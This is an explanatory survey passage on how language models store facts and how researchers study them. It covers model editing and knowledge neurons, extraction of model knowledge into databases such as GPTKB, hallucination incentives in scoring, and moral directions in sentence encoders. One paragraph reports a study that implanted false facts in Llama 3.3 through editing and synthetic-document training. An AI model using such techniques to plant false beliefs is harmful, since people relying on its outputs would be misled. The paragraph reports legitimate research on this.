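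### Whether a successful edit shows where the fact was

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact and edited it at nine layers. They measured success as the new answer's gain in probability, as a share of the largest possible gain.

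Tracing often located facts well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6, where it usually edits, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful when tracing located the fact there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

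Nearly all the edits succeeded, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Their explanation is that tracing shows where hidden states carry information about the answer, while editing shows where a change can override it. Each layer adds to a running total, so one large addition can outweigh what several other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, which would explain why edits work at so many layers.

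Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with identifying the right token, the last one in the subject's name. But their result removes the main reason for treating ROME's success as proof of where a fact is stored. Someone can write a new answer into a layer whether or not the old answer was there, and the old one may still be somewhere in the weights.

### Knowledge neurons

A bolder proposal is that each fact depends on a handful of neurons, where a neuron is one key together with its value. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that a fact such as Canada's capital depends on two to five neurons. To find them, a program gradually raises each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level and adds up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds. Setting the selected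 neurons to zero then makes that answer less likely.

Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also did this to "scattered", which is not plural but often occurs with plural nouns. The changes in probability rarely altered BERT's grammatical choices, reversing at most 5.2% of them. For facts, an earlier evaluation had found success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and the data. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

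Pretraining treats grammar and facts alike, so a network might well handle them by the same means, and finding them in similar neurons does not show that the facts are missing. The failed edits are stronger evidence. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also changed Canada's capital to Rome, but the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". The second result is weaker evidence, since models often cannot reverse facts they learned in pretraining either.

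Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, asked whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. They used the ParaRel templates, which Elazar and colleagues had written to test consistency. If N_i is the set of neurons found for wording i, their score is

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons in more than one } N_i}{\text{number of neurons in any } N_i}$$

In Llama 3 with eight billion weights, 77% of facts scored below the researchers' threshold under all three methods for finding neurons. These facts averaged about 0.03. The threshold is a matter of choice, but even the facts above it averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

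Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons found with one wording of each fact and tested whether this also worked for the other wordings. The success rate was 4% for the low-scoring facts and 30% for the rest. For the low-scoring facts, erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the rate to 40%, but the model's score on unrelated questions fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled. They conclude that neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects the ones needed for each query.

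The search methods may cause some of the mismatch, although Chen and colleagues designed their score to tolerate such errors. Meng and colleagues found methods of this kind, which measure how the answer responds to each neuron, less informative than causal tracing. If the result is right, it conflicts with the idea that a fact is stored like a database entry, because in a database different queries about Dante's birthplace all read the same row.

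### Neurons for people and places

There is better evidence for neurons that stand for a person or place and give access to several facts about it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for them in seven models using 200 well-known people, cities and other entities. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For each entity they wrote prompts on different subjects, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked neurons by

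$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activity})^2}{\text{standard deviation of activity}}$$

so that a neuron ranks highly if its response is both strong and steady across the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities. Misspellings of Barack Obama's name mostly led to the same neuron, and the researchers found similar results for acronyms and for names in other languages.

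To test whether the model relied on these neurons, the researchers multiplied the Obama neuron's activity by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump barely changed. The same selective loss occurred for 131 of the 200 entities. The researchers then replaced names with an X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activated the neuron for the missing person. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

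These are strong effects for single neurons, but the entities were all popular and the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each. The effects were weaker in the other six models. The results fit ROME's use of the subject as the key. In this model, the early layers seem to identify the subject, and later layers supply facts about it, such as the name of Obama's wife, which the neuron itself does not contain.

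### Edits that do not carry over

In a database, changing one triple changes the answer to every query that uses it. If a user changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, a query for the city where he studied returns Boston instead of Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which edited language models passed about 90% of tests that reworded the edited fact, but only about 50% of tests on facts that follow from it, such as the city in this example.

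*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, which tests whether editing one fact also changes the related facts that should change. Prominent editing methods often failed, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. The problem has persisted. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical methods, on average, changed about 63% of the facts that should have changed and preserved 65% of those that should have stayed the same. Newer methods do better on some questions. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, in 100 edits about well-known entities, AlphaEdit answered 48% of one type of two-step question correctly, compared with 26% for MEMIT. On logical consequences, the scores were 21% and 19%.

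Even the direct success rates were often too high, because when an answer had several tokens, many tests supplied the correct earlier tokens while the model produced the later ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), every method tested scored lower when the model had to write the whole answer itself.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspected that edits merely link a name to a word. They edited a model to give English instead of French as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The model still completed the sentence with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed such negated queries on all four datasets. Negated sentences have many correct completions, as in Kassner and Schütze's tests of BERT, but after this edit "English" is the one wrong language.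 They also tried editing with the negated sentence, that her native language is *not* English, and the model still tended to give English as her native language. Accuracy also dropped significantly when the edited models had to classify the new fact as true or false, which is a fairer test because it has a definite answer.

These experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, but located edits work no better in a much larger one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The false fact rarely carried over to such tasks when they used AlphaEdit. It usually carried over when they instead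 trained the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, mixed with ordinary web pages.

The comparison is uneven, since the documents contained far more information than AlphaEdit's short statements. The result does agree with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can use a fact more easily if it appeared in varied text during training. Training on documents also had limits. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

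*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) proposes an explanation for part of the problem. Suppose a model learns through further training that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. Asked for her country, it answers Japan, but asked for the head of state of her country, it may name the leader of her old one. Three models stated the new fact correctly 97% to 100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of two-step questions that relied on it. That 30% should be compared with the 51% to 55% they answered correctly, without reasoning in writing, on similar questions about facts learned in pretraining.

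Shi found that, in the two-step question, the hidden state at "her country" still resembled the old country more than Japan. When Shi replaced it with the model's own hidden state for "Japan", taken from a neutral sentence, accuracy in Qwen2.5 rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. The model could take the second step but was starting from the wrong country. Shi therefore added a term to the training loss:

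$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here h_t(d(s)) is the hidden state at layer t for a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the woman, and e_t(o) is the original model's hidden state for Japan at the same layer. The loss is smallest when the two match. With this addition, Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 54% for its own facts. Edits therefore fail to carry over partly because of the editing methods, and the failure does not prove that networks cannot store a fact in a usable form. The edits still had side effects. Among questions about the same relation for other subjects, the model correctly answered only 66% of those it had got right before the edit.

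### How much fits in the weights

Researchers can measure how much a network stores without knowing where. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts written as triples and calculated how many bits the learned facts contained. The models stored at most about two bits per weight, even when each weight was rounded to eight bits, so facts took up about a quarter of the available space. At this rate, a model with seven billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of facts, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

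Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. They used random data, which has no regularities to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. In outline, if there are N equally likely strings and the trained model gives the right one a probability of P, it has memorised

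$$\log_2 N - \log_2 \frac{1}{P}$$

bits of that string. This equals zero if the model does no better than chance and log₂ N if it is certain. The total stopped growing once the model was full.

The figures of two and 3.6 bits per weight measure different things, although Li describes the second as a refinement of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could retrieve and use in other tasks. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model could reproduce, whether or not it could answer a question about it. The difference therefore does not show that each weight has room for another 1.6 bits of facts.

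The result also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for very small models that memorised random labels. All these figures are averages over a whole network. They can be used to estimate the maximum number of facts a model can hold, but not to tell whether particular weights store a given fact.

### Whether "entry" is the right word

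Researchers still disagree about how strongly the evidence shows that facts have a location in the network. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats the studies of feed-forward layers as strong evidence that facts are stored there, whereas *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) calls factual storage "distributed but partially localizable". The second description is more accurate, because feed-forward layers clearly matter for recall but the experiments have not isolated a set of weights that holds one fact and nothing else.

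"Entry" is a reasonable word for how a model reaches its facts, at least for famous subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, where a single neuron can work like the heading of an encyclopedia article. The word is misleading for the facts themselves. A database keeps Dante's birthplace in one row, and queries about the city and the country of his birth both read that row. But a model may use different neurons for two wordings of the same question, and changing its answer to one question can leave its answer to a related question unchanged. Meng and colleagues' term, "factual association", fits better because associations can overlap and do not each need their own row.

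## Whether a model's knowledge can be written out as a database

Even if a model does not store each fact in its own row, researchers can build a database by asking it for facts and recording the answers. A research group based mainly in Dresden has tried this on a very large scale since 2024. Its project, GPTKB, prompts a model for everything it can state about a subject and stores the answers as triples. Those answers determine the next questions, so the researchers do not have to choose the topics in advance.

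### From one engineer to a hundred million triples

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who proposed organising knowledge by links in 1945. Their program works as follows:

1. It asks the model for all the facts it knows about a subject, as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and five or ten for obscure ones, and allows an empty list if the model does not know the subject.
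2. It asks the same model which objects in these triples are named entities. MIT is one, but a date is not.
3. It adds each new entity to a queue and returns to step 1 with the next in line.
4. At the end, it merges duplicates.

The program reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The researchers stopped it at a depth of ten steps, after 27 hours and $3,500 in fees (including trial runs). It had queried GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million entities and received 101 million triples covering 2.9 million of them.

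GPT-4o-mini had used 788,000 different names for relations, including "instanceOf" and "isA", which mean the same. To merge them, the program compares each relation name r with all the more frequent ones and merges it into the most similar if their similarity exceeds

$$\text{threshold}(r) = \text{clip}\left(1.4 \cdot \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}},\; 0.75,\; 0.95\right)$$

where f(r) is the number of times r occurs, f_max is the count for the most common relation, and "clip" keeps the result between 0.75 and 0.95. Rare names therefore merge more easily than common ones. This left 567,000 relations. The program also merged people who had similar names, the same birth date and enough identical triples, but it did not do this for rivers. The Elbe kept five entries under slightly different names, three giving its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

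### Telling Munich from *Munich*

The group repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Both databases identified entities by name, so they could merge the city of Munich with Steven Spielberg's film *Munich*, or treat two names for the same region as separate entities.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, which deals with this by giving each entity an identifier and a short description. Suppose GPT-5.1 lists "Munich" among the notable works of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names and shows them, with the triple, to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini can pick one, reject them all or answer that it is unsure. If it rejects them all, GPT-5.1 writes a description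 of the new entity, and GPT-5-mini compares this with other entries of exactly the same name. Each decision affects the options for later ones, so the program can run only some of them in parallel, and construction took 70 days.

GPTKB 2.0 keeps 309 law faculties called "Faculty of Law" apart. It lists 30 members of the eurozone, compared with 365 when the program identified entities by name alone. The true number is 21, and the excess comes partly from confusion between countries and their governments. In manual checks of 100 cases each, 98 mergers of entries with the same name and 91 mergers of entries with different names were correct.

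The program creates the identifiers. Hu and colleagues note that language models learn from strings of text and have no stable identifiers for the things those strings refer to. The identifiers give the finished database a structure, and the experiment gives no reason to think the model's weights share it.

### How much of it is true

The table compares the three runs. The accuracy figures come from automatic checks of about 1,000 triples per run.

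| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True triples | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible triples | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false triples | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
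| Entities also in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |

For the first two databases, a Llama model read excerpts from five web pages about each triple and judged whether they supported it. "Plausible" means that the excerpts were consistent with the triple but didn't confirm it, so 31% probably underestimates GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge could write its own search queries and also saw GPT-5.1's description of the subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of triples judged true fell to 80% without the description.

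The choice of judge matters even more for the share of false triples. Hu and colleagues had three models judge triples from GPTKB 2.0 without descriptions. The models rated 76% to 84% of the triples as true, but two rated less than 2% as false and the third, Llama 4 Scout, rated 19.9% as false. Llama 4 Scout used fixed search queries, much like the judge of the GPT-4.1 database, which rated 19.5% as false. Much of the drop from 19.5% to 1.7% in the table may therefore come from the change of judge.

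Manual checks suggest that accuracy improved. People found 75 of 100 triples correct in the GPT-4.1 database and 94.5% of 200 in GPTKB 2.0, although a second checker disagreed with the first on ten of the 100 triples that both assessed. In the one comparison under equal conditions, with about 20,000 entities per model, the judge could confirm 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 and 78% from GPT-4o.

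*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) contrasts GPT-4.1's 75% with its 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects. The two scores measure different things, since MMLU offers four answers to choose from and also tests reasoning. Still, one might have expected a model to do better than 75% when it can choose which facts to state.

Not all the errors come from the model. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. Nine had ambiguous, obscure or non-existent subjects. The other nine had odd relations, probably because the program had merged relations that should have stayed separate.

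An entity missing from Wikidata may be real, or the model may have invented it, as GPT-4o-mini did with "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". A second check of GPT-4o-mini's database, by name, found only about 30% of its entities in Wikidata. Most of the GPTKB 2.0 entities that Wikidata lacks are real, since checkers could verify 90.5% of a sample of them. GPTKB 2.0 shares only roughly one million of Wikidata's 113 million entities. Many of Wikidata's entities are scholarly articles, but GPTKB 2.0 clearly can't replace Wikidata's coverage.

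### Whether the process ends, and whether it repeats

All three large runs stopped before the model had nothing left to add. The first two stopped at a depth of ten steps, and in GPTKB 2.0 the model had been asked about only one million of the 1.6 million entities. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, therefore tried three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They used the original procedure without the final merging and ran it ten times per topic with GPT-4.1-mini. All 30 runs ended on their own. A Babylon run took about three hours and produced roughly 1,670 entities and 11,700 triples.

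Repeated runs gave databases of similar size but with different contents. To compare the sets of entities A and B from two runs, Giordano and Razniewski used the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one run lists Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another lists Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, they share one of four distinct names, so J is 0.25. The average J was 0.33 for Babylon and 0.51 for the DAX. At 0.33, two runs of equal size share half their names. When near-synonyms also counted as matches, 58% of Babylon's entities and 69% of the DAX's had a match in another run.

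Many of the remaining differences between runs arose because a run never reached the entity that would have led to the missing one. The Celestial Bull, for example, appeared with the same seven triples in two Babylon runs and was missing from the other eight. Its absence from those eight is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4.1-mini lacks those facts. Well-known entities were more stable, with a similarity of 0.51 for the most popular quarter and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata.

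Changing the starting entity or making the model's word choice more random made almost no difference, but changing the language made a large difference. The program found 412 entities in Turkish and 11,759 in Italian. The Italian run was still going when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours, and the German and French runs did not end either. These runs kept adding variants, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Even after translation into English, only 28% of entities had a match in a run in another language.

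Whether a run ends also depends on the model. Runs with gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 ended, but those with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and the small European model Teuken did not. The researchers stopped Llama 4 Scout after it had produced 2.5 million triples about ancient Babylon, most of them invented or off topic. One off-topic entity was Iraq's central bank, which was founded in 1947.

Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026, *GPTKB Studio*) later completed runs on Babylon in German and Italian with Llama 3.3, so the earlier failures were not due to the languages alone. Their largest run, on Germany, ended after 6.3 days with 223,237 triples. They also note that the group did each of the three big runs only once, so nobody knows how closely a second GPTKB 2.0 would match the first.

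One remedy is to keep only what several runs have in common. When Giordano and Razniewski compared the entities shared by three Babylon runs with those shared by three others, the proportion of matches rose from 58% to 75%. This method requires several times as many queries and tends to discard obscure entities, which are the least stable. They did not test whether the remaining facts were more accurate.

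### An encyclopedia from memory

Triples leave out much of what a model can write about a subject. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles without search, again starting with Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and a DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 each wrote about 120,000.

They then randomly sampled 1,000 of the articles GPT-5-mini had written. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. For these, another model extracted up to ten claims per article and compared them with the Wikipedia page. It found support for 68.4% of the claims and contradictions for 1.2%, and could not settle the other 30.5%. The share of supported claims fell from 94% for subjects one link away from Bush to 56% for those six links away, while the share of contradicted claims never exceeded 2%.

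Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that there is just less evidence to check its claims against. The figures do not establish this, because an invented detail about an obscure subject would rarely contradict its Wikipedia page. In their later paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), they acknowledge that the unsettled claims may be either little-known facts or plausible inventions. One example in the paper favours the first reading. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and did not settle the other six, but other websites confirmed five of those six.

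The three models' encyclopedias covered very different subjects. Of all the subjects in the first 120,000 articles from each model, only 7.3% appeared in all three. The researchers attribute this to differences in knowledge, but early choices of links also affect which subjects come later, and a model may have knowledge of subjects it had not reached by article 120,000.

### What writing it out adds

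Razniewski and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models could not replace databases but could help people build them, for instance by providing a second check on new entries. The table below lists their main points of comparison and what GPTKB 2.0 offers on each.

| | Wikidata | A model queried directly | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all contents | Yes | No | Yes, but only what one run brought out |
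| Separate things with the same name | By identifier | From context, unreliably | By identifier, with some errors |
| Give sources | Commonly | No | No |
| Correct one fact | Edit the entry | Difficult, with side effects | Edit the entry, but the model stays the same |
| Stay up to date | Editors add facts | Further training | A new run with a newer model |
| Return nothing when nothing is known | Yes | Often not | Yes, but the model may know facts that the run missed |

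The main benefit of such a database is that people can count and compare a model's statements. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew of more men or more women, it answered men, but the GPT-4.1 database records 1.16 women for every man. Their conclusion that ChatGPT's answer is false is premature, because only about 22% of the people in the database have a recorded gender, and GPT-4.1 may state gender more often for women. In GPTKB 2.0, which comes from a different model, men outnumber women by about two to one.

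GPTKB 2.0 lets users trace each fact back to the prompts and decisions that produced it, but not to the document from which GPT-5.1 learned it. An editor can fix a wrong triple in the database within seconds, but GPT-5.1 will go on producing the error. Changing the model's weights instead would risk the side effects of model editing.

### When the right answer is nothing

In Razniewski and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 invented a wife for Alan Turing and named Sally Ride and other astronauts as the first woman on the moon, although none of them landed there. GPTKB's prompt explicitly allows an empty answer, and GPT-4o-mini gave one for half of the subjects it was asked about. Some of those subjects were probably not named entities, and the prompt requires an empty list for these too.

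GPT-4.1 used this option less often when Ghosh and colleagues asked it about marriages. Marriage is symmetric, but only 16% of the spouse triples in the model's database had a counterpart in the other direction. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing counterparts. It gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, an empty answer in 13%, and a made-up answer in the rest.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such answers by the way developers train and test models. If a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones in some area, pretraining will lead it to produce some false ones. Most tests then reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and no answer earns zero. A guess that has probability p of being right earns on average

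$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Many tests set c to zero, so that even a wild guess is worth making. If c is 1, guessing pays only when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and if c is 3, only when p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the established tests, since adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else.

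## The case that moral norms can be read out in the same way

After Petroni and colleagues had BERT complete sentences about birthplaces and capitals, a group based mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt had it complete sentences about right and wrong. In *Language Models have a Moral Dimension*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) took the results on facts as background and used both the LAMA method and a new one they developed. The group had already worked for two years on a program that rates actions by comparing questions with answers.

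### The Moral Choice Machine

That program works with sentence vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole sentence. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, obtained theirs from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. To rate murdering people, the program converts the question "Should I murder people?" and the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not" into vectors. It then calculates

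$$\text{score} = \cos(q, y) - \cos(q, n)$$

Here q, y and n are the vectors for the question, the "yes" answer and the "no" answer. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so a negative result means the question is closer to "no". The program averages the results for ten questions, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?".

To test the program, the researchers ranked about 20,000 verbs by how much closer they were to positive words, such as "love" and "paradise", than to negative ones, such as "cancer" and "vomit". They took the top 50 as "Dos" and the bottom 50 as "Don'ts". The Dos scored an average of −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369, and the program's scores had a 0.73 correlation with the verbs' closeness to positive words. But this only compares one measure derived from text with another. The Dos include "brunch" and "picnic"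 and the Don'ts include "rot" and "suppurate", so the ranking may reflect how pleasant a word is more than whether people approve of the action.

In an extended version of the paper, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) scored whole phrases. "Kill time" scored slightly above zero (0.009) and "kill people" below it (−0.047). However, "eat animal products" had the lowest score of all (−0.061), "torture prisoners" scored slightly above zero, and "eat meat" and "be vegetarian" were both among the 25 most negative phrases. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but this rose to 0.019 when the researchers described the people as "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny". They also found the same problem with negation that Kassner and Schütze had found in BERT.

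They then retrained the encoder on different texts to see whether the scores would follow the source. "Go to church" ranked 11th among about 125 phrases after training on religious books and national constitutions, but 94th after training on news from 1987, as one would expect if the scores reflected the norms in the text. But after training on the religious books and constitutions, "kill people" ranked 67th and "be moral" 121st, which is hard to explain that way.

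### Moral sentences with a blank

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues replaced the encoder with BERT in *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) and reported more accurate scores. In 2021 the group also queried BERT-large directly, with LAMA-style sentences of the form "[action] is a ___ behaviour".

Some completions are sensible. BERT-large completed "Stealing money is a ___ behaviour" with "criminal", at a probability of about 55% if the published figures are natural logarithms. Its first choice for "Being a good person" was "good". But for "Harming strangers", the main results list "dangerous", "normal" and "natural", at about 5% each. The model's first choice there was "common", at about 25%, but the researchers had removed that word from these lists because they considered it too general. Odder answers appear in the full list in their supplement, where BERT-large's first choice was "criminal"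 for both "Apologizing" and "Pursuing a career".

The same few words, such as "common", "normal", "natural", "dangerous" and "criminal", came up for most actions. This resembles the "guided guessing" that Cao and colleagues found with facts.

Schramowski and colleagues thought the words often matched people's expectations, but objected that the method does not measure how right or wrong an action is. "Criminal" is about the law, "dangerous" about risk and "common" about frequency, and nothing in the output puts them on one scale. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed words, such as "good" and "bad", would have produced a number, but the researchers went back to sentence vectors.

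### The moral direction

Their new method looks for a direction in the space of sentence vectors along which approval increases. It uses Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences, and has five steps:

1. Choose 64 verbs. The researchers chose 24 positive ones, such as "hug" and "thank", 24 negative ones, such as "murder" and "slander", and 16 others, such as "eat", "go" and "lie".
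2. Put each verb into the ten questions of the Moral Choice Machine.
3. Convert the questions into vectors and average the ten vectors for each verb.
4. Find the direction along which these 64 averages differ most, known as their first principal component.
5. Measure how far any new phrase lies along that direction.

In symbols, if v_i is the average vector for verb i and v̄ is the mean of all 64, the direction m and the score of a phrase with vector u are

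$$m = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{64} \big(w \cdot (v_i - \bar{v})\big)^2, \qquad \text{score}(u) = u \cdot m$$

Suppose sentence vectors had only two numbers, one for approval and one for whether an action is physical (positive) or verbal (negative). "Hug" might be (2, 1), "thank" (2, −1), "kill" (−2, 1) and "slander" (−2, −1). These verbs differ most in the first number, so m is (1, 0), and a phrase at (0.8, 0.5) scores 0.8. The calculation finds a line without using any labels, and the researchers decide what to call the line and which end is positive.

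In the real data, this direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the 64 verbs. To compare the scores with people's views, the researchers asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries yes-or-no questions such as "Should I steal money?" In the table, 1 means everyone said yes and −1 means everyone said no. The researchers divided the direction scores by the largest, that of "killing people".

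| Action | BERT's words, without "common" | Direction score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | normal, rare, natural | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | dangerous, normal, good | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | normal, criminal, natural | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | criminal, dangerous, bad | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Harming strangers | dangerous, normal, natural | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
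| Having a gun to defend myself | natural, dangerous, bad | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating humans | dangerous, criminal, human | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | dangerous, healthy, prohibited | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Across all the questions, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with those of the online participants, so they account for roughly 61% of the variation in people's answers. The direction separates killing time from killing people and gives harming strangers as low a score as the students did, although the cloze query had produced "normal" and "natural". But it gives eating meat almost the same score as eating humans. The students were evenly split on eating meat and most of the online participants approved of it, so the score is wrong for both groups, and no single score could have been right for both.

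The researchers also tested the direction on sentences written by other people, taken from ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios with moral labels from crowdworkers. Some scenarios come in pairs that differ in a detail, such as whether someone shoots at a paper target or at a person. The direction gave the acceptable version the higher score in 84.16% of 966 pairs, where chance would be 50%. The researchers had no access to GPT-3's hidden states, so they gave it two solved examples and then asked it the survey questions. Its answers matched the majority view of participants 86.48% of the time, compared with 53.98% for random answers.

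They used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an older text generator. Before GPT-2 added each word, the filter removed candidates that would take the sentence below a set score. The share of prompts that led to at least one extremely toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%. This is useful, but a program that recognised insults and threats, with no information about norms, might do as well.

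### How much the choice of verbs builds in

The researchers picked mostly very positive or very negative verbs, so the verbs unsurprisingly differ mainly in that respect. If they had instead picked "lift" (0.5, 2), "carry" (−0.5, 2), "ask" (0.5, −2) and "reply" (−0.5, −2) in the two-number example, m would be (0, 1), and the method would measure how physical an action is.

They checked this with three random sets of 64 common verbs. The first principal component explained only 14% to 15% of the variation, and its correlations with the students' answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The method therefore cannot be relied on to find approval unless someone selects verbs that differ in it. Still, two of the three random sets produced a component fairly close to approval, which suggests that approval is one of the main ways Sentence-BERT's vectors for these questions differ. The questions may contribute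 to this, since all ten are about whether an action is acceptable or desirable.

Another check used verbs from the group's earlier lists of Dos and Don'ts, none of them among the original 64. The resulting direction had a correlation of 0.92 with the original, so the choice of positive and negative verbs does not matter much. But the group chose the verbs on those lists by their closeness to words like "paradise" and "vomit", so the check cannot show whether the direction measures moral approval or pleasantness. Later studies of model internals have tried to separate the two.

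The survey is also a less independent test than it seems, because 23 of the 24 verbs in the published list of survey phrases are among the 64 that define the direction. A phrase like "torture my friend" probably gets much of its score from "torture", which the researchers had already placed among the negative verbs. The ETHICS pairs are better evidence, because both sentences often contain the same verb and can then be told apart only by context.

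The choice of verbs thus determines which direction the method finds, but not where a new phrase falls along it. The information that killing time is harmless came from Sentence-BERT. It may not have come from pretraining alone, since Sentence-BERT's developers had trained BERT further on labelled pairs of sentences. The result also depends on the model used, as the researchers found several moral directions and no clear single one with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

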